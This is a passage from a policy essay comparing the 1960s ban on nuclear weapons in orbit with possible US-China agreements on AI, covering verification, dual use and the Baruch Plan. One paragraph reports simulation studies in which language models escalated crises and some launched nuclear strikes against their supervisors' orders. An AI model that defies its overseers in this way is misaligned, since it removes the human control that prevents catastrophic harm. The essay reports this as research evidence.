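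Experts interviewed by VOA suggested how to fill the gaps. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent that broke into websites in either country would be a likely trigger for a notification. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and said news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

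Such a channel could be useful even if neither side slows down. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack, and a prompt explanation could prevent retaliation. But they would have to believe the explanation, and a government that had attacked deliberately would also call it an accident. The channel is therefore more useful if the two sides have already exchanged some technical information, which each may be reluctant to reveal.

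Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as the US-China relationship allowed. He thought China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up.

The American government also set a firm limit on the dialogue, which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he concedes that "we have to watch it", VOA reports. Some members of Congress disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Like the American government, China has not offered to slow down.

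Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff (2026).

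Bessent's two phrases would have different effects. Requiring a human role in every military decision would rule out many autonomous weapons, while banning autonomy in major actions would still allow it in minor ones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their opponents, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendation. A human could then take part in a decision but have little influence on it. Without a written text, neither government can cite a specific term that the other has broken, and under either version both can keep developing military AI as fast as they like. In the same interview, Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

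## How nuclear weapons were kept out of orbit

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit also began with non-binding statements. In September 1962 an American official said in a speech that his government had no plans to put such weapons there. In October 1963 the United Nations General Assembly called on every state to keep them out of orbit, and in January 1967 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning them. The superpowers reached this agreement during some of the worst years of the Cold War, which included the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War.

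### Plans for orbital bombs

American engineers were studying bombs on satellites before anyone had launched one. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono 2025), a history of American space diplomacy, describes a 1946 Douglas Aircraft Company study that found a satellite could serve as a missile but would be more useful for reconnaissance, weather forecasting and communications. In 1955 the National Security Council also considered satellites a poor choice for bombing.

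The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 revived the idea of bombing from orbit. In 1958 the Air Force generals Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt wanted to start research immediately, in case the Soviet Union did. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Air Force to leave orbital bombing out of its plans. Preliminary studies went ahead anyway, under titles such as "Earth Satellite Weapon System". A RAND analyst calculated that dropping a bomb straight down from orbit would take far too much fuel, but that the amount would be manageable if the bomb descended over several thousand miles.

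Supporters claimed that a bomb already overhead could strike within minutes, and that satellites would be harder for an enemy to detect and attack than bases on the ground. Thomas Schelling thought critics had dismissed the weapon too quickly, because orbital bombs might strengthen deterrence if they made the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, less confident of getting away with a surprise attack.

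In 1961 Khrushchev boasted that the rockets that had carried two cosmonauts into space could deliver "other loads" to any place on Earth. He had some basis for this, since Soviet engineers had begun the first of three designs for a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) that March. A FOBS missile enters orbit, then brakes to come down on its target before completing a full circuit. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs 600 to 1,200 miles, high enough for radar to give about fifteen minutes' warning. A FOBS missile could fly as low as 125 miles, which would cut the warning time sharply. It could also approach the United States over the South Pole, while the American warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England faced north.

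### Nuclear explosions in space

The superpowers never placed nuclear weapons in orbit, but they exploded some in space. The physicist Nicholas Christofilos had suggested that the Earth's magnetic field would trap electrons from a nuclear explosion and form a shell of radiation that could disable incoming missiles. The United States secretly tested the idea with three explosions in 1958, and the field did trap the electrons. The United States and the Soviet Union then largely stopped nuclear testing. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and its new tests included two small explosions in space that October.

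On 9 July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb about 248 miles above the Pacific. In Hawaii, some 900 miles away, hundreds of streetlights went out and burglar alarms went off. Communications between the United States and Australia failed for twenty minutes. Electrons from the explosion, trapped by Earth's magnetic field, damaged at least six satellites, including a Soviet one, Britain's first satellite and the American communications satellite Telstar.

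Buono shows that American officials drew opposite lessons from the test. The Air Force saw that a nuclear explosion could destroy satellites, and it used the results to develop an anti-satellite missile, Program 437. President Kennedy worried about the radiation's effect on American astronauts and on the Moon landing he had promised. He told officials there was little use in warning the Russians about electrons in orbit "and then going ahead and doing it ourselves". British astronomers, Soviet cosmonauts and newspapers around the world condemned the test. The Soviet Union still carried out two more of its own in October, one of which started a fire that burned down a power plant in Kazakhstan.

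Starfish Prime gave both superpowers a selfish reason to stop testing nuclear weapons in space, because the radiation damaged satellites regardless of who owned them. It gave them less reason not to station bombs there, since a bomb in orbit damages nothing until somebody uses it.

### From a speech to a resolution

In the spring of 1962 Canada proposed banning nuclear weapons in space. Both superpowers had supported such a ban before, but only as part of general disarmament, which nobody expected soon. In May Kennedy ordered the State Department to set up a committee on space negotiations. The committee advised him to oppose a separate ban because the proposal lacked inspections. Kennedy then asked whether a simple declaration might be in the American interest if each side monitored the other by its own means. Raymond Garthoff, the committee's secretary, told him that nobody had fully examined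 this, and Kennedy ordered a further study.

Meanwhile the administration announced its own restraint. "We have no program to place any weapons of mass destruction into orbit," Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said on 5 September 1962, in a speech quoted in a declassified paper released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites. He said an American programme would be the greatest possible stimulus to a Soviet one, but warned that the United States would follow if the Soviet Union put weapons in space. A State Department planning paper from 1963 set out the same policy of keeping such weapons out of orbit "so long as the USSR refrains" and seeking "a tacit or negotiated" ban.

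The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, objected to a ban because they thought orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles on land and in submarines. They also feared that a ban without inspections would set a bad precedent, and that the Soviet Union could develop a weapon in secret while the United States developed none. Kennedy approved the proposal in early October despite these objections. According to a memorandum from Kaysen, his deputy national security adviser, Kennedy wanted to be told before anyone put it forward at the United Nations.

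The first American approach, on 17 October 1962, failed because Soviet officials would accept a ban only if the United States gave up its military bases in Europe and Asia. The Cuban missile crisis had begun by then. It made American military officials want protection in case the Soviet Union put bombs in orbit, so in August 1963 Kennedy gave Program 437 top priority. But the crisis also made arms control more urgent for both governments.

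The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dealt with testing first. In July 1963 their negotiators agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days, after disputes over inspections had blocked a wider ban for years. The treaty still allowed underground nuclear tests but prohibited them in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side trusted its own instruments to detect an explosion.

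In September 1963 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the UN General Assembly that his government was ready to ban nuclear weapons from space, and Kennedy made a similar statement there the next day. On 17 October the assembly adopted Resolution 1884 by acclamation. The resolution, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), welcomes the superpowers' stated intention not to station weapons of mass destruction in space and calls on all states to refrain from doing so.

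The resolution came thirteen months after Gilpatric's speech and was not legally binding, which suited Kennedy. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he thought a resolution would avoid trouble with Congress, and the United States could make a separate statement in place of a withdrawal clause.

### Why Washington did without inspections

Nine days before the vote, senior American officials met to decide what arrangement they could accept. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records how they thought they could manage without inspectors. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, said the plan depended on relatively few objects being in orbit, and that the United States would have reason to worry if between 100 and 500 appeared.

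The Soviet Union could have put a few bombs into orbit unnoticed, but they would have added little to what its missiles could already do. A force large enough to matter would have needed many launches, which the United States could see. Buono recounts that Cyrus Vance, a senior Pentagon official, made much the same argument to senators in 1967. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, small-scale cheating offered so little gain that deterring it required little monitoring.

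The check could work only if the ban had no large exceptions. The Joint Chiefs wanted to reserve the right to orbit small nuclear weapons, perhaps for defence against missiles or satellites. Wiesner objected that once large numbers of nuclear-armed defence satellites were allowed, "the one check on the arrangement" would be gone. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said that "weapons of mass destruction" had to include every nuclear weapon, or "we had better not go into the arrangement at all". The general representing the Joint Chiefs agreed.

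The memorandum also shows that the Joint Chiefs, who had complained about a ban without inspections, were "opposed to accepting inspection in this case". It gives no reason, but a likely one is that an inspector checking American satellites for bombs would also have seen the cameras on the spy satellites. At the same meeting, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) representative said his agency's only problem was that the Soviet Union might use the debate to attack other uses of space. Rusk replied that the Soviets now seemed to be tacitly accepting reconnaissance and doing it themselves.

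The United States therefore risked little. It had no orbital bombs to give up, the resolution left it free to change its mind, and it was building a missile that could attack satellites if the Soviet Union cheated.

### The treaty of 1967

The resolution became a treaty partly because of the race to the Moon. In early 1966 an uncrewed Soviet spacecraft made the first soft landing there, and American officials began to worry that astronauts might arrive before any binding rule barred territorial claims. In May President Johnson proposed a treaty. The superpowers submitted drafts on the same day in June, and the American negotiator, Arthur Goldberg, later recalled that the two sides were already in 80 per cent agreement. Much of the treaty's text came from earlier UN resolutions and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959.

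Inspection was still hard to agree on, even for Moon bases, which did not yet exist. The United States wanted full access to them at all times, while the Soviet Union would allow only reciprocal visits. According to Buono, the dispute ended when the United States accepted reciprocal visits with reasonable notice and, in exchange, the Soviet Union dropped its demand that countries hosting American satellite-tracking stations give Soviet engineers the same access. No country gained a right to inspect objects in orbit.

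The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967. The US Senate approved it by 88 votes to none in April, after General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, assured senators that military work in space would continue and probably increase. It came into force on 10 October. By June 2024 it had 115 parties, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*.

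Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty contains its main limits on weapons. In the first paragraph, states promise "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction, and not to install them on celestial bodies or station them in space "in any other manner". The second paragraph, as the Federation of American Scientists summarises it, reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, military manoeuvres and tests of any kind of weapon there.

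| Activity | Article IV |
|---|---|
| Keeping a nuclear weapon in orbit or on the Moon | Forbidden |
| Building a military base or testing a rifle on the Moon | Forbidden |
| Firing a nuclear missile that passes through space | Not forbidden |
| Keeping a conventional weapon in orbit | Not forbidden |
| Launching an anti-satellite weapon from the ground | Not forbidden |
| Spying or relaying military messages by satellite | Not forbidden |

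These gaps exist because the ban uses the words "place", "install" and "station", and covers only weapons of mass destruction. A missile on its way to a target passes through space without being stationed there. According to an older edition of the Arms Control Association's fact sheet, some analysts argue that the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes rule out every kind of weapon. But a legal study published by the Space Studies Institute points out that the treaty reserves only the Moon and other celestial bodies exclusively for peaceful purposes, which presumably leaves out Earth orbit. The gaps were already known in 1966, when India's delegation called it "disastrous" that the American text did not cover conventional weapons.

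### Explaining the restraint

Orbital bombs were expensive and poor weapons. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes while the planet turns beneath it, so each pass crosses the equator about 1,500 miles west of the last. A bomb that has just passed its target may therefore not come close again for hours, while a missile in a silo can reach the same target in about half an hour at any time. A country would need many satellites to keep a few within reach of a target. The CIA estimated in 1962 that orbital weapons would compare badly with ordinary missiles in accuracy, reaction time and vulnerability until the end of the decade.

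For this reason some historians dismiss the treaty. Walter McDougall called it "all show and no substance" as a way of making space a sanctuary. But the superpowers bought many weapons of doubtful value in those years, often because they feared the other side would get them first. The Soviet Union worked on three versions of FOBS, and the Joint Chiefs expected orbital weapons to improve. The orbital bomb's weaknesses made restraint easier, but each side still needed some reason to think the other would hold back too.

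Reconnaissance helps explain the timing. The United States relied on satellites to count Soviet missiles, and until 1963 the Soviet Union insisted that spying from space was illegal. If all military uses of space had become illegitimate, the Americans would have lost their best source of information. So in 1962 Kennedy had his officials argue that a satellite could be military and still be peaceful, and a ban on orbital bombs supported that distinction. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* likewise finds that Kennedy wanted rules to protect the uses of space he valued and block those he wanted neither side to have.

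The Soviet Union changed its position once it had useful spy satellites of its own. A timeline by Black, Khan and Young dates the end of its campaign against "espionage satellites" to October 1963, the month of Resolution 1884. The timing looks like a tacit bargain, but the American records describe only an impression that the Soviets had stopped objecting.

Buono gives more weight than many historians to public feeling, especially the widespread belief that space should stay free of war. Kennedy's speeches about a "sea of peace" and the anger over Starfish Prime support this view. But at the 8 October meeting, officials discussed Congress, wording and how to get out of the arrangement, and nobody mentioned the sanctity of space. They had already accepted the ban in principle, however, so the meeting may be poor evidence of what first persuaded Kennedy.

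The superpowers never banned anti-satellite missiles, although these also threatened the peace of space and each side could watch the other test them. Both countries had missile programmes under way and expected a real military benefit from them. Orbital bombs promised little benefit, and because neither country had deployed any, a ban didn't require anyone to destroy weapons or disband a force. This suggests that low military value and the lack of deployed weapons mattered more than public feeling or the ability to watch launches. But this is only one comparison, and the United States had a particular reason to want a defence against satellites while it could not inspect them.

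### How well the ban has held

The first challenge to the Outer Space Treaty came two days before it was signed, when the Soviet Union carried out its first fully successful test of a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS). When U.S. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced the weapon that November, he said it did not violate Article IV of the treaty because it did not complete an orbit. Some officials at the State Department and NASA thought it clearly violated the article. The National Security Council preferred to treat FOBS as an extension of the ordinary missile problem, since such missiles would presumably carry warheads only in wartime.

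That reading suited a government that did not want to lose its new treaty over a weapon it considered inferior. It was also reasonable, since a missile on the ground is not stationed in space and a test without a nuclear warhead puts no nuclear weapon there. The Soviet Union abandoned FOBS within twenty years and, according to Buono, never put a warhead into orbit. The treaty may have helped, but the Soviets had no reason to orbit one in peacetime anyway, because FOBS was designed to be launched in wartime.

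States developed anti-satellite weapons with few limits. *Apes on a Treadmill in Space* (Koplow, 2021) counts 61 anti-satellite tests by the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, and China, most of them decades ago. In 2007 China shot down one of its own satellites, ending an informal pause in destructive testing. India has also destroyed a satellite in a test.

Attempts to fill this gap have failed. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1977 and 1979 without result. Russia and China later proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space, but Koplow notes that it would not cover weapons launched from the ground, which are the main concern today. American governments have also objected that it has no means of verification. No state had used an anti-satellite weapon in combat when Koplow wrote.

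The most serious challenge to Article IV came in 2024, when the United States accused Russia of developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon for use against other satellites. Russia denied it. That April, the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and to call on states not to develop weapons designed to be placed there. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution, arguing that it should have covered weapons of every kind.

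Developing such a satellite would not break Article IV, but launching it with the weapon on board would. The accusation also shows a weakness in the reasoning of 1963. Wiesner and Vance could tolerate a few hidden bombs because a few more bombs aimed at cities would hardly change the balance of power. But a single bomb aimed at satellites could do great damage. Starfish Prime disabled several satellites when very few were in orbit, and there are now thousands. Counting launches would not reveal a nuclear weapon on one of these satellites.

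### Interceptors in orbit

The United States is meanwhile planning to put conventional weapons in orbit. Its Golden Dome missile shield is to include satellites that shoot down ballistic missiles in flight. The shield is meant to stop rogue attacks and "decapitation" strikes, which aim to kill a country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Like orbital bombs, each interceptor would spend most of its time far from where it might be needed. No such fleet exists yet (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026).

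In April 2026 the US Space Force announced contracts with 12 companies to develop prototypes, with $3.2 billion available. Around the end of November it dropped several firms from the competition, including SpaceX, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Russian news site The Insider. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that building and launching the interceptors could cost more than $700 billion, nearly four times the $185 billion usually quoted for the whole shield. The general in charge has said he will abandon the interceptors if they prove too expensive, and the Democrats who take control of Congress in January doubt that they are needed. The shield's first large tests focused on software and command systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

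Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty allows these interceptors if they carry no nuclear warheads. Cost may still stop them, as it helped to stop orbital bombs.

### What stayed out of space

As far as is publicly known, no country has ever stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit or on the Moon. This has held for the almost sixty years since the treaty, through long periods of hostility and without inspections in orbit. Weapons have entered space in other ways, though. By Buono's count, the superpowers exploded nine nuclear weapons there before they banned such tests, and they went on to develop missiles that cross space and others that destroy satellites.

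The ban prohibited a kind of weapon that neither side had deployed and that few of their experts thought worth the money, so it did not reverse an arms race already under way. It was still an achievement, because fear of the other side could have led both to build the weapon anyway.

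## How far the space precedent applies to AI

The best-known advocate of the space ban as a model for AI is Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy. In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) points out that the superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty in the middle of the Cold War, before anyone had walked on the Moon. She thinks the world was at least as dangerous then as it is now. If rivals could agree on rules in 1967, people who work on AI should not assume that agreement is impossible today.

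Harding counts the treaty's narrowness as a strength. Its negotiators settled what they could, so rules were in place when the first astronauts landed on the Moon. They also wrote those rules in firm language. Quartz contrasts the treaty's flat prohibition of military bases on the Moon with a principle adopted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that "AI should benefit people and the planet".

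In her 2024 book *AI Needs You*, Harding rejects the common comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. In 2026 she urged policymakers to think of the Space Race instead of an arms race, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. But the treaty's main rule on weapons is itself a nuclear arms control measure, so anyone who distrusts nuclear comparisons has some reason to distrust the space comparison too.

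The record of the 1960s supports her case more strongly than her essay does. Both superpowers gave up orbital bombs about a year after the Cuban missile crisis, although the American Joint Chiefs expected such weapons to improve. This shows that hostile powers can give up a military option before trying it. Whether they would give up an option in AI depends on how closely it resembles an orbital bomb.

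### Orbital bombs and frontier AI

| Feature | Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963 to 1967 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | Low | Disputed, possibly decisive |
| Substitutes | Missiles on land and in submarines | Older or slower-developing AI |
| Signs of a serious violation | Many rocket launches | Computing inside a guarded building |
| Developers | Two governments | Several companies in at least two countries |
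| Civilian and military use | Easy to tell apart | Often the same model |
| Already in use | No | Yes |
| What the rule covers | Stationing weapons in a place | A use, or development itself |

The first two rows matter most. A country that gave up orbital bombs kept its missiles, which did the same job better. A country that stopped improving its AI would keep its existing models, but they would be an adequate substitute only if its rival stopped too. Those who expect AI to bring a decisive advantage see no substitute for it.

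Violations would also be harder to detect than the launches needed to put a force of bombs in orbit, because forbidden training can take place inside an ordinary data centre. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned by a 1987 treaty. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Even inside a data centre, inspectors would have no comparable test for whether an AI model will do harm, because methods for interpreting a model's inner workings are still too immature to give conclusive evidence.

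Private companies now do most frontier AI work. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant models a Stanford index tracked in 2022. He adds that international organisations are often badly suited to dealing with companies directly. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, only encouraged the private sector to obey the law.

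Harding concedes that the space treaty's drafters did not foresee companies like SpaceX, and *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler, 2025) finds the treaty system ill-equipped for the growth of commercial launches. Still, Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. An AI treaty could include the same rule, but it would be difficult to get governments to apply it to companies on which they think their national lead depends. In the 1960s, contractors built rockets mainly to government order, whereas AI companies have their own customers and investors.

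The superpowers also acted before either had nuclear weapons in orbit to remove. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that this is a key difference from AI, because businesses already use algorithms everywhere. A ban on current AI would take away something millions of people rely on, though a ban on a future capability would not.

The final row of the table concerns the rule itself. The space ban has a clear boundary, since it forbids nuclear weapons in orbit but not in a warehouse on Earth. AI has no such boundary because a copy of a model can run wherever there are enough suitable chips. A rule for AI would therefore have to limit how people develop or use a system.

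### Why dual-use technology is hard to limit

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot explain why some arms control fails. In their 2023 study, Vaynman and Volpe identify two properties that matter. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how its makers develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when military and civilian versions look alike, and if the technology is widely used, a close look also reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

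Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies. Some changed over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Satellites until 1970, long-range missiles after 1970 (2 cases). The best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft, tanks (16 cases). Agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear fuel (6 cases). Agreement possible with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 (5 cases). Almost no agreements |

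The space ban was agreed during a short period when conditions for it were unusually good. In the 1960s satellites did only a few specialised jobs, and an American intelligence report of 1966 concluded that a Soviet programme to put bombs in orbit would be "extremely difficult" to hide. By the late 1970s both armies and businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but could not work out how to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to check such a ban could reveal too much.

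This supports Harding's advice to agree early, and gives a better reason for it than she does. But easy verification was not enough by itself to produce a ban. Both superpowers wanted anti-satellite missiles, so they did not ban them even in the 1960s, when satellites were still easy to tell apart.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the hardest technologies to control, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is used everywhere. They call the challenges "insurmountable", but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. Their 29 cases exclude technologies that only help other weapons work, such as electricity and microprocessors, and they describe AI as an enabling technology of this kind. Their argument also concerns rules that allow civilian AI and forbid military AI. Inspectors would not need to tell the two apart under a limit on every large training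 run, whoever funds it. Checking compliance would still expose commercial and military secrets, and signatories would give up civilian benefits that a narrower ban would preserve.

Their alternative is to regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. A rule against using AI to attack hospitals, for example, can rely on evidence of the attack. They admit that nobody can respond until the damage is done. That delay might be acceptable for a cyberattack, but not for a system that its makers can no longer control.

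### The race on the ground continued

The space ban did not slow the nuclear arms race. Fujimoto and Benz recount how the superpowers kept building more destructive weapons and fitting more warheads to each missile. The ban shows that rivals can agree to give up one form of competition while competing as hard as ever in others.

Each government may have been able to give up orbital bombs because it had other ways to threaten its enemy. An agreement to slow down AI development would require both sides to limit the competition itself, which the space ban did not do. The ban is therefore poor evidence that rivals could agree to the kind of common rule recommended on the basis of AI race models, but it is reasonable evidence that narrower bans are possible.

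### What a true counterpart would be

The closest AI equivalent would be a narrow ban on something neither side much wants. Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control shows how little a state must want it. Suppose there is no monitoring at all, so that a cheat is exposed only when the forbidden weapon appears. The condition for compliance then becomes

*G* ≤ *S* + *k*/λ

where *G* is the gain from cheating successfully, *S* is what the two states save by keeping the deal, *k* is the cost of cheating in each period and λ is its chance of success. With the earlier figures of *S* = 20, *k* = 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 30, when everything in dispute is worth 100. Below that limit, states can keep a ban without inspectors. Orbital bombs were probably well below it.

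The space precedent applies well to a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Leaders have little wish to hand over that decision, and human officers can readily fill the role instead. Experiments also give leaders a reason for caution. Fujimoto and Benz describe one in which five language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated conflicts, and a few of their choices were nuclear attacks. In a later study of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. These were role-playing exercises with general-purpose models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how a purpose-built system would perform.

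Outsiders could not see a violation of the ban, because the software would sit inside some of a state's most secret systems. The ban would therefore work only if states had little temptation to break it, whereas the space ban was also supported by the fact that other states could see launches. The temptation is not always low, because a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may want retaliation to be automatic. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system for that purpose, although it left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

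The ban would also have to stay narrow. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the American armed forces plan a network that uses AI to sort and analyse information for commanders, and connecting nuclear command to it is one of their priorities. Keeping AI out of the whole warning and command system would therefore deny the military something it wants. The understanding that the United States and China reached in 2024 avoids much of this problem by focusing on human control and, like the space ban, does not restrict the wider race.

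**Fully automated AI development.** A ban on AI systems that design their successors without meaningful human oversight would slow the race much more, but it has little in common with the space ban. If such a system brought a decisive advantage, a side that cheated successfully might gain everything in dispute. In the example, *G* would then be 85, because the cheating side would get 100 instead of the 15 it could expect from a conflict. If cheating also had a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, the other side would have to detect 75 per cent of attempts for the ban to hold. Human-led research is a substitute, but a poor one if automated research is many times faster. The boundary is also unclear, because companies automate research gradually and no single event is equivalent to putting a bomb into orbit.

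A ban on fully automated research would start to resemble the space ban if both governments became convinced that they would lose control of such research, because it would then be worth little to either. However, engineers on both sides could calculate for themselves why an orbital bomb was a poor weapon, but no similar calculation shows how likely automated research is to escape control. A government that thinks the danger is small will see a ban as a sacrifice.

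Another candidate for comparison is lethal autonomous weapons, which Harding's book discusses alongside the 1967 treaty, according to the Morning Star. Their military value is too high for a close match with the space ban. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that competitive pressure for speed could gradually push humans out of battlefield decisions. He considers a total ban unrealistic, but is deeply concerned about AI in nuclear systems.

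### The Baruch Plan

The superpowers had already tried and failed to control a dangerous technology as a whole. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written by American officials and scientists, proposed international control of atomic energy. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, which made Soviet cooperation essential. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no great power could veto.

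The Soviet Union objected that it would have to admit inspectors first, in return for what the forum essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* calls a "pinky promise" that the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The two sides argued until 1949, when the first Soviet nuclear test effectively ended the chance of a central authority.

The plan failed even though people had seen what the technology could do. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that atomic bombs had just destroyed cities, while future technologies may give no such warning before governments have to act. It adds that radical proposals become politically possible when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international affairs are in crisis. Both conditions existed in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful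 Technology*, find that such proposals can win broad support, but that it may be fragile and cynical. For example, a government can endorse international control because it expects the other side to refuse.

The Baruch Plan was the opposite of the space ban on almost every feature in the first table. It covered the technology itself, including peaceful uses, and it needed inspectors inside a closed country. The United States already had the weapon and would have kept its advantage until the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to trust it to disarm afterwards.

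Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to get ahead first and regulate afterwards has the same weakness, and a Chinese official could object to it for the same reason that Soviet officials objected to the Baruch Plan. A pause that froze an American lead would have a milder form of this problem.

### Two bans without inspectors

Narrower nuclear agreements followed. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 and later, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, checked that civilian plants were not making material for bombs. States accepted intrusive inspections partly because nuclear plants reveal little about the rest of a country's military. According to Vaynman and Volpe, West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but mentioned no risk to other parts of their armed forces. An AI company that serves both businesses and the military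 would have more secrets to protect from inspectors.

The Biological Weapons Convention is an even closer comparison because, like the space ban, it has no formal inspection system. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in violation of the convention until defectors exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method, partly to protect its companies' secrets.

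The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons but, as far as anyone knows, kept the ban on nuclear weapons in space, though neither had inspectors. This complicates the National Institute for Public Policy's prediction that China would cheat on AI agreements as the Soviet Union did on nuclear ones. Whether the Soviet government cheated depended on what it could gain and how easily it could hide the cheating. A biological weapons programme can look like ordinary medical research, whereas a force of orbital bombs would have needed a series of launches. AI development is more like biology than the space technology of the 1960s, so an AI treaty without verification would be very risky unless it banned something that neither side wanted.

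### What the comparison can be used for

Some critics reject every comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Chesterman observes that nuclear energy involves specific materials and a well-defined set of techniques, while AI is a loose term for technology with very wide uses. Atomic bombs are expensive and hard to hide, and he expects AI weapons to be neither. Fujimoto and Benz cite three more differences from a 2023 article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: companies lead AI development, AI is digital, and it advances so fast that it may change before negotiators finish.

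These are good reasons not to copy a nuclear treaty. The objection that AI can be hidden is strongest for a finished model, which anyone with the files and enough chips can run. It is weaker for training the most advanced models, which takes huge data centres and chips that only a few companies can make.

Fujimoto and Benz defend the analogy while accepting that it is imperfect. They say that nuclear arms control is the longest record of hostile superpowers developing ways to check on each other, and that AI researchers already understand its basic ideas. The second reason is weak, because familiarity can make a bad comparison persuasive. They also suggest that replacing "nuclear weapons" with "AI" in a history of the Cold War would produce a similar story. But the Cold War story depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for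 AI.

The record is more useful for identifying the conditions under which rivals have agreed. Tim Fist makes this kind of argument in Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*, where he notes that seismic monitoring made a nuclear test ban treaty possible. His claim that better monitoring can make an agreement possible could hold even if AI and nuclear weapons are very different. But any two cases in the record differ in more than one respect, so nobody can be sure which condition led rivals to agree.

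These conditions can also change. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. Within a decade, missiles had moved into silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe show that the United States then stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites changed in the opposite direction, and the chance to limit weapons in space largely disappeared. AI seems to be changing as satellites did, with armed forces and businesses building it into more of their work. Inspections that would be acceptable now could reveal too much in a few years.

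## What an AI agreement would need in order to last

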